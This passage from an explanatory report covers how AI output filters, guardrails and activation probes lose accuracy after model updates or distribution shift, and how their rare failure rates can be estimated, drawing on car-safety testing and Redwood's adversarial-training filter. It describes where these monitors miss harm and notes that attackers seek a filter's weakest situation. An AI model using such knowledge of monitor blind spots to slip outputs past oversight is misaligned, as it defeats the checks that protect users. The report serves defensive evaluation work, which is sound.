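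The second model can't provide a trustworthy estimate of the guardrail's overall accuracy. GPT-5.4 gave only verdicts, and the other models' probabilities were badly calibrated on held-out data, with an expected calibration error of at least 20.6 percentage points. Averaging such probabilities over a month of traffic could easily produce an accuracy estimate that is 20 points too high or too low. Faulkner and colleagues recommend the method for ranking decisions rather than estimating accuracy.

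The second model's ranking of decisions by how likely they were to be correct was more useful. The guardrails' error rates on the pooled data were 33% to 44%. By keeping only the highest-ranked decisions, an operator could retain 24% to 36% of all decisions with an error rate of at most 10%, and send the rest to a stronger model. But finding the cut-off for a 10% error rate required the labels of the held-out data, which an operator in this situation doesn't have.

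Faulkner and colleagues tested a stricter case, in which not even software may read the text, by giving a small network only noisy binary fingerprints of it. For all three guardrails, the network's accuracy was within about three points of that achieved by always trusting the guardrail.

### What a test for shift can show

A general test for shift asks only whether two sets of scores come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, for example, finds the largest gap between two cumulative curves:

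D = maxₛ |F₀(s) − F₁(s)|

F₀(s) is the share of old scores at or below s, and F₁(s) is the share of new ones. If D is larger than chance would explain, the test raises an alarm.

In Shire and Kim's comparison, this test flagged more damaged cases than any other method, but it also flagged 45.7% of the undamaged ones. It detects any sufficiently large change in the scores, even among low scores that never come near the threshold. With 1,000 scores before and 1,000 after, a gap of about 0.06 is significant at the usual 5% level. In the example with normal curves, raising every score by 0.15 would produce such a gap but increase the false-positive rate only from 1% to about 1.5%. With more data, the test detects even smaller changes.

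The test can also miss important changes. If only the highest scores change and the false-positive rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the curves may differ by no more than 0.01, well below the 0.06 difference needed to detect a change.

A loss of recall is even harder to detect in live traffic. If a service produces 100 harmful outputs in a million and recall falls from 90% to 40%, 50 more outputs score below the threshold, which raises the share of outputs below it by only 0.005 percentage points. If the definition of harm changes but the text stays the same, the scores don't change at all. An alarm is therefore a reason to label a sample of outputs, but the lack of an alarm is only weak evidence that the filter still works.

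### What to store and re-run

Before an update, the deployer of a probe should store

- the harmless items that set the threshold, because the updated model can't produce new scores from the old scores alone;
- labelled harmful items of each kind;
- the threshold, the probe's weights, the layer it reads and the constants used to rescale the activations.

After the update, the deployer scores the harmless items at the old threshold and resets the threshold if the false-positive rate has changed. The deployer then measures recall on the harmful items at the new threshold. The harmless items must resemble the service's traffic, so the deployer needs to add new examples as the traffic changes.

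Stored answers come from the old generator, so to test an output filter, the deployer should also store the prompts, have the new generator answer them and get people to label the new answers. This is essential for a filter that reads only text, because it would give the old answers the same scores as before.

Measuring recall separately is necessary because resetting the threshold can undo only a change that affects harmful and harmless scores alike. In the example with normal curves, if every score rises by 0.5, a new threshold of 2.83 restores both the 1% false-positive rate and the 75% recall. If only the harmless scores rise by 0.5, the same threshold restores the false-positive rate, but recall falls to 57%. Lowering the threshold to recover the lost recall would raise the false-positive rate again. AUROC falls from 0.983 to 0.961, too small a drop to trigger the AUROC check.

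Something like this happened in the Mistral-7B test with the largest rise. Recall was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after the reset. On the second dataset, it was 71.3% before the update and 62.6% after the reset. In the other tests of that group, recall stayed close to its old value or rose.

A probe that isn't retrained after a model update can perform worse, and how much worse depends on the kind of update. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested such frozen probes on two models after 12 kinds of update. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, did so in 43%. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, likewise found that fine-tuning a model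 to refuse harmful requests degraded frozen probes much more than quantisation did.

Across all of Duan's updates, the harmfulness probes lost a median of 10 points of recall at a 1% false-positive rate, while their median AUROC fell by only 0.024. Probes that read responses may be more vulnerable than those that read prompts. In a small check of 12 cases, AUROC fell by 0.082 for response probes and by 0.030 for prompt probes.

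Retraining the probe on the updated model usually works, and in Duan's tests it recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Another repair, which needs no labels, runs prompts through both models and fits a map from the new activations back to the old ones. Duan counted a case as repaired if the map recovered half the lost AUROC or raised AUROC above 0.70, and all 111 damaged cases met that criterion. But when Shire and Kim tried two ways of fitting such a map, one left the false-positive rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases and the other did so in 13, so the threshold needs rechecking after this repair too.

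## Estimating how often a rare failure gets through

The number of harmful outputs that reach users depends on both the filter's recall and how often the generator produces such outputs, so an operator can't calculate it from recall alone. For the most serious harms, this number should be tiny, which makes it hard to measure. Developers of automated cars have the same problem with fatal crashes.

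### Adding up the failure rate

A failure here means that the generator produces a harmful output and the filter passes it. The failure rate F is the share of all outputs that are failures, and it is a sum over situations:

F = Σₛ P(s) × P(harm | s) × P(miss | harm, s)

Each output belongs to exactly one situation s, such as a language or a subject. P(s) is the share of outputs in that situation, P(harm | s) is the share of those that are harmful, and P(miss | harm, s) is 100% minus the filter's recall on those harmful outputs.

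This example uses an invented service with a million outputs and two situations. Its miss rates are close to those of MOOD's 9B filter on familiar and withheld harm.

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 990,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmful outputs | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Share of harmful outputs missed | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Failures | 10 | 70 | 80 |

The failure rate is 80 in a million. Multiplying the average harm rate by the average miss rate gives only about a quarter of that. The average harm rate is 200 in a million, and the average miss rate over all traffic is 0.99 × 10% + 0.01 × 70% = 10.6%, so the product is 21 in a million.

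The second average is wrong because it weights the unfamiliar situation by its 1% share of the traffic, even though half of the harmful outputs occur there. Weighting each situation by its share of harmful outputs gives a miss rate of 40%, which leads to the correct answer.

The true rate at which harmful outputs get through equals the product of the harm rate and the miss rate, each averaged over traffic, plus the covariance between the two rates across situations. The product alone is therefore too low whenever the filter tends to miss more in situations where the generator produces harmful output more often. This is likely because both problems can have the same cause. In a language with little safety training data, for example, the generator may refuse less often and the filter may also recognise less of the harmful output.

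### The rule of three

The most direct way to estimate the failure rate is to draw outputs at random, run the filter on them and have people check the ones it passes. Often they will find no failures, but the rate may still be above zero.

If the true rate is p and the n trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

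(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step approximates ln(1 − p) as −p, which is accurate when p is small. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, a clean run of n trials would happen less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that a filter fails at most once in 100,000 outputs, a tester needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. For 99% confidence, the 3 in 3/n becomes 4.6.

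If failures do turn up, the tester needs more trials to reach the same bound.

| Failures seen | 95% upper bound | Trials needed for a bound of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 775,000 |

The trials must be independent, but outputs from the same conversation usually aren't. Suppose the 300,000 outputs come from 1,000 long conversations, and the filter tends to catch either everything or nothing in a conversation. The test then provides little more information than 1,000 independent trials would, so the bound is closer to 0.3% than to 0.001%.

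Checking the outputs is also slow. A generator can write 300,000 answers in hours, but at one minute per answer, people would need 5,000 hours to read them. They would also miss some failures, and if they notice only 90% of them, the bound rises from 3/n to 3.3/n.

### How far automated cars would have to drive

The best-known use of this calculation is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report on how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. This would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

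Measuring a rate takes much longer than putting an upper limit on it. The calculation is the same as Berlin's rule for false-positive rates, with deaths in place of false alarms and miles in place of harmless examples. To measure the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until it had caused about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. At the time, Google's test cars had driven themselves about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers need other kinds of evidence as well as test driving.

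By the same calculation, measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within 20% would take about 9.6 million outputs. Developers could generate that many, but few could afford to have people check them all.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post from December 2025, a safety researcher objects that the RAND calculation leaves out everything developers know about a car before its test drives. The researcher argues that nobody would develop a car without taking many precautions first, and that test driving should add to the confidence those precautions justify. The researcher adds that strong claims are still hard to prove, and that the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence.

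Suppose a tester knows that a filter's failure rate is either 1 in a million or 1 in 10,000. After 30,000 trials without a failure, a tester who initially gave the worse rate a probability of 10% should lower it to 0.6%. One who started at 50% should lower it only to 4.9%. Both have learned a lot, even though the test is far too small to establish a rate of 1 in a million by the rule of three. But their probabilities still differ by a factor of eight.

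### Known and unknown driving scenarios

Carmakers also test particular situations instead of only counting miles. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by inadequate design or performance rather than by a fault. In one of its examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. An output filter can similarly miss an unfamiliar kind of harm even though nothing in it is broken.

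The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas, which Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) describe in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*. A scenario is hazardous if it makes the car behave hazardously.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | No action needed | Estimate the risk and reduce it to an acceptable level |
| Unknown | No action needed | Search for such scenarios, and show by statistical testing that the remaining risk is low enough |

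*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) explains that an unknown hazardous scenario becomes a known hazardous one when developers discover it, and a known safe one when they fix the problem. The number of scenarios in a category doesn't measure its risk, because fixing one common scenario can prevent more harm than fixing a thousand rare ones.

For anyone who has read the MOOD results, insecure code is now a known hazard for filters trained on similar data. MOOD's harms were new to the filters but not to the researchers, who had to think of them in order to build the test. Its results therefore can't tell an operator how many hazards nobody has thought of yet. For those, *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) reports that the standard suggests 16 methods of evaluating the remaining risk. (SOTIF stands for "safety of the intended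 functionality", the subject of the standard.)

The standard covers misuse that developers can reasonably foresee, such as a driver falling asleep. But it excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse, so it offers little help with jailbreaks.

An annex to the standard contains a calculation similar to the multiplied averages above. It multiplies four numbers to get the rate of an injury: the rate of a hazardous behaviour, the chance that it occurs in a dangerous scenario, the chance that nobody controls the situation, and the chance that an injury of a given severity follows. In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) object that several behaviours and scenarios can lead to the same injury, so the calculation should sum over them. They add that each probability should depend on everything earlier in the chain.

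One proposal is to add up a separate product for each combination of triggering condition, behaviour and event. Because an accident can involve more than one combination, the sum is an upper bound on the rate of injury. The bound holds only if the developers have identified every combination that leads to injury.

Putze and colleagues also point out that the car itself affects how often it encounters each situation. A car that mostly takes motorways, for instance, will more often be behind a truck. A filter could similarly change its own traffic. If it blocks a harmful answer in English, the user may ask again in another language, which raises that language's share of traffic. An operator who measured P(s) before installing the filter would then have the wrong values.

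### Traffic that the test did not cover

The rule of three is a statement about the distribution that the trials came from. Suppose a share ε of real traffic comes from situations that were absent from the test, and the failure rate in those situations is g. A clean test of n trials then supports only

F ≤ (1 − ε) × 3/n + ε × g

and it contains no information about g. With 300,000 clean trials, the first part is at most 1 in 100,000. If 1% of traffic is in the unfamiliar situation from the table, where 70 of 10,000 outputs are failures, the second part adds 7 in 100,000. The true rate could then be eight times as high as the test seemed to show. If the unfamiliar share grows to 10%, it could be about 70 times as high, although neither the filter nor the generator has changed.

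More trials from the old source reduce only the first part. For an attacker who always uses the filter's weakest situation, ε is 1.

### Sampling the likely failures more often

Random sampling spends most of its trials on outputs that are almost certainly harmless. In stratified sampling, the tester instead decides how many outputs to take from each situation, measures the failure rate in each one and combines the results using the true traffic shares:

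F̂ = Σₛ P(s) × (failures in s / trials in s)

Suppose the tester of the invented service can check 20,000 outputs. A random sample would contain 1.6 failures on average, and the standard error of the estimate would be 79% of the true rate. If the tester instead checked 10,000 outputs from each situation, they would expect about 70 failures in the unfamiliar one, and the standard error would fall to 41%. Random sampling would need about 75,000 outputs to be equally precise.

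However, the 10,000 familiar outputs would probably contain no failures, so the estimate would leave out the familiar situation's 10 failures per million. By the rule of three, the tester could conclude only that this situation contributes at most about 300 per million, which is nearly four times the true total. Stratified sampling is therefore good for measuring a known weakness, but it takes many trials to show that the filter is safe on common traffic. The tester also has to know the traffic shares. If the unfamiliar share is really 2% instead of 1%, the estimate will be about half the correct value.

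Importance sampling applies the same idea to individual outputs. If p(x) is the probability of an output x in real traffic, the tester draws from another distribution, q(x), in which failures are more common. Each failure then counts in proportion to how much more or less likely it was in real traffic:

F̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × fᵢ

Here fᵢ is 1 if output i is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The estimate is correct on average as long as q can produce every output that could be a failure.

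For example, suppose 1 in 10,000 outputs is about a certain dangerous subject, and the tester makes these half of a sample of 1,000. Each of them has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, and each of the others has a weight of 0.9999 / 0.5, or about 2. If the tester finds 40 failures on the dangerous subject and none elsewhere, the estimate is

40 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.000008

A random sample would have needed about 5 million outputs to contain 40 failures. But a single failure among the other 500 outputs would have added 2 / 1,000 = 0.002 to the estimate, making it about 250 times higher. An estimate may therefore be low just because the sample happened to miss the heavily weighted failures.

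A tester can also use the filter's scores to choose the sample, by checking more of the outputs that scored just below the threshold. These are probably harmful more often than outputs with very low scores. This works badly if the filter gives an unfamiliar harm a very low score, because the tester will rarely sample such outputs, and each one sampled will have a large weight in the estimate.

### Redwood's story filter

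An early attempt to measure a very low failure rate shows how much a few heavily weighted failures can matter. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a model that continues stories and a filter that was supposed to block any continuation in which a character was injured. The story model and the filter were both small by today's standards, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

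Of 100,033 ordinary continuations, 2,447 contained an injury, and the final version of the filter missed two of them. It also blocked about a quarter of the harmless ones, which would be far too many for most chatbots. Labellers disagreed about 391 of the continuations, so a few labelling mistakes could easily have changed the result.

When the filter blocked a continuation, the system drew another, up to 100 times. A user would therefore usually get an answer even if the filter rejected nearly all continuations of their prompt. To account for this, Ziegler and colleagues weighted each prompt by 1 divided by the share of its continuations that the filter accepted. The weights ranged from 1 to 100.

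They estimated a failure rate of 0.000022, or about 1 in 45,000, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.000056. They warn that this interval is probably too narrow, because the sample may have left out a few heavily weighted failures that would make the true rate much higher. The weights should add up to roughly the number of prompts, about 100,000, so sampling one more injury that the filter missed, with a weight of 100, would have raised the estimate to about 0.001, more than 40 times the published figure.

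The filter also looked much less reliable when people tried to make it fail. Contractors using a tool that suggested changes of wording needed an average of 26 minutes to find an injury that the final version would pass, compared with 13 minutes for the first version. Random trials did not reveal this improvement. In 100,000 trials on ordinary stories, Ziegler and colleagues could not distinguish the four versions of the filter, which each missed two or three injuries.

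### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

Researchers have also tried to estimate probabilities so low that random sampling would probably find no examples. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested ways to do this on small language models with one, two or four layers. They drew strings of tokens at random from known distributions as inputs, and the rare event was the model ranking one particular token as the most likely to come next.

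They first ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution to find the true probabilities, and chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method then had a budget of only 65,536 runs. They compared two approaches:

- Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the chosen token more likely and weights the results as described above.
- Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to its activations or output scores, and calculates how much of that distribution lies where the chosen token would win.

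One version of activation extrapolation splits each input's activations into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines the first part from one input with the second part from another, so 65,536 inputs provide about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. The estimate is accurate if the parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts may still depend on each other.

Both approaches did better than random sampling, and importance sampling generally did best. Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because it doesn't have to find an input that causes the rare event. Importance sampling does, and will probably estimate zero if it can't find one.

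Neither approach is ready for testing output filters. Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which someone testing a real filter doesn't have. They also knew the exact distribution of the inputs, but nobody can write down the distribution of what users will ask. Finally, a computer can instantly check whether a model predicted a given token, but a person often has to judge whether a filter has passed something harmful.

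In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead start from individual prompts. Each prompt has an elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the behaviour in question. They base their forecasts on the extreme upper end of these probabilities, because a few unusually effective prompts can account for most of the risk.

Suppose the highest elicitation probability is 1 in a million among 100 prompts, 1 in 100,000 among 1,000 prompts and 1 in 10,000 among 10,000 prompts. If the pattern continues, the worst of a million prompts will produce the behaviour about 1 time in 100. The forecast also assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones, so it could be far too low if users move to a new subject or language.

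To apply this to a filter, a tester would measure the chance that a prompt leads to a harmful answer and the filter passes it. Research on rare behaviour in language models continues, for example in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), but nobody seems to have published such a forecast for an output filter.
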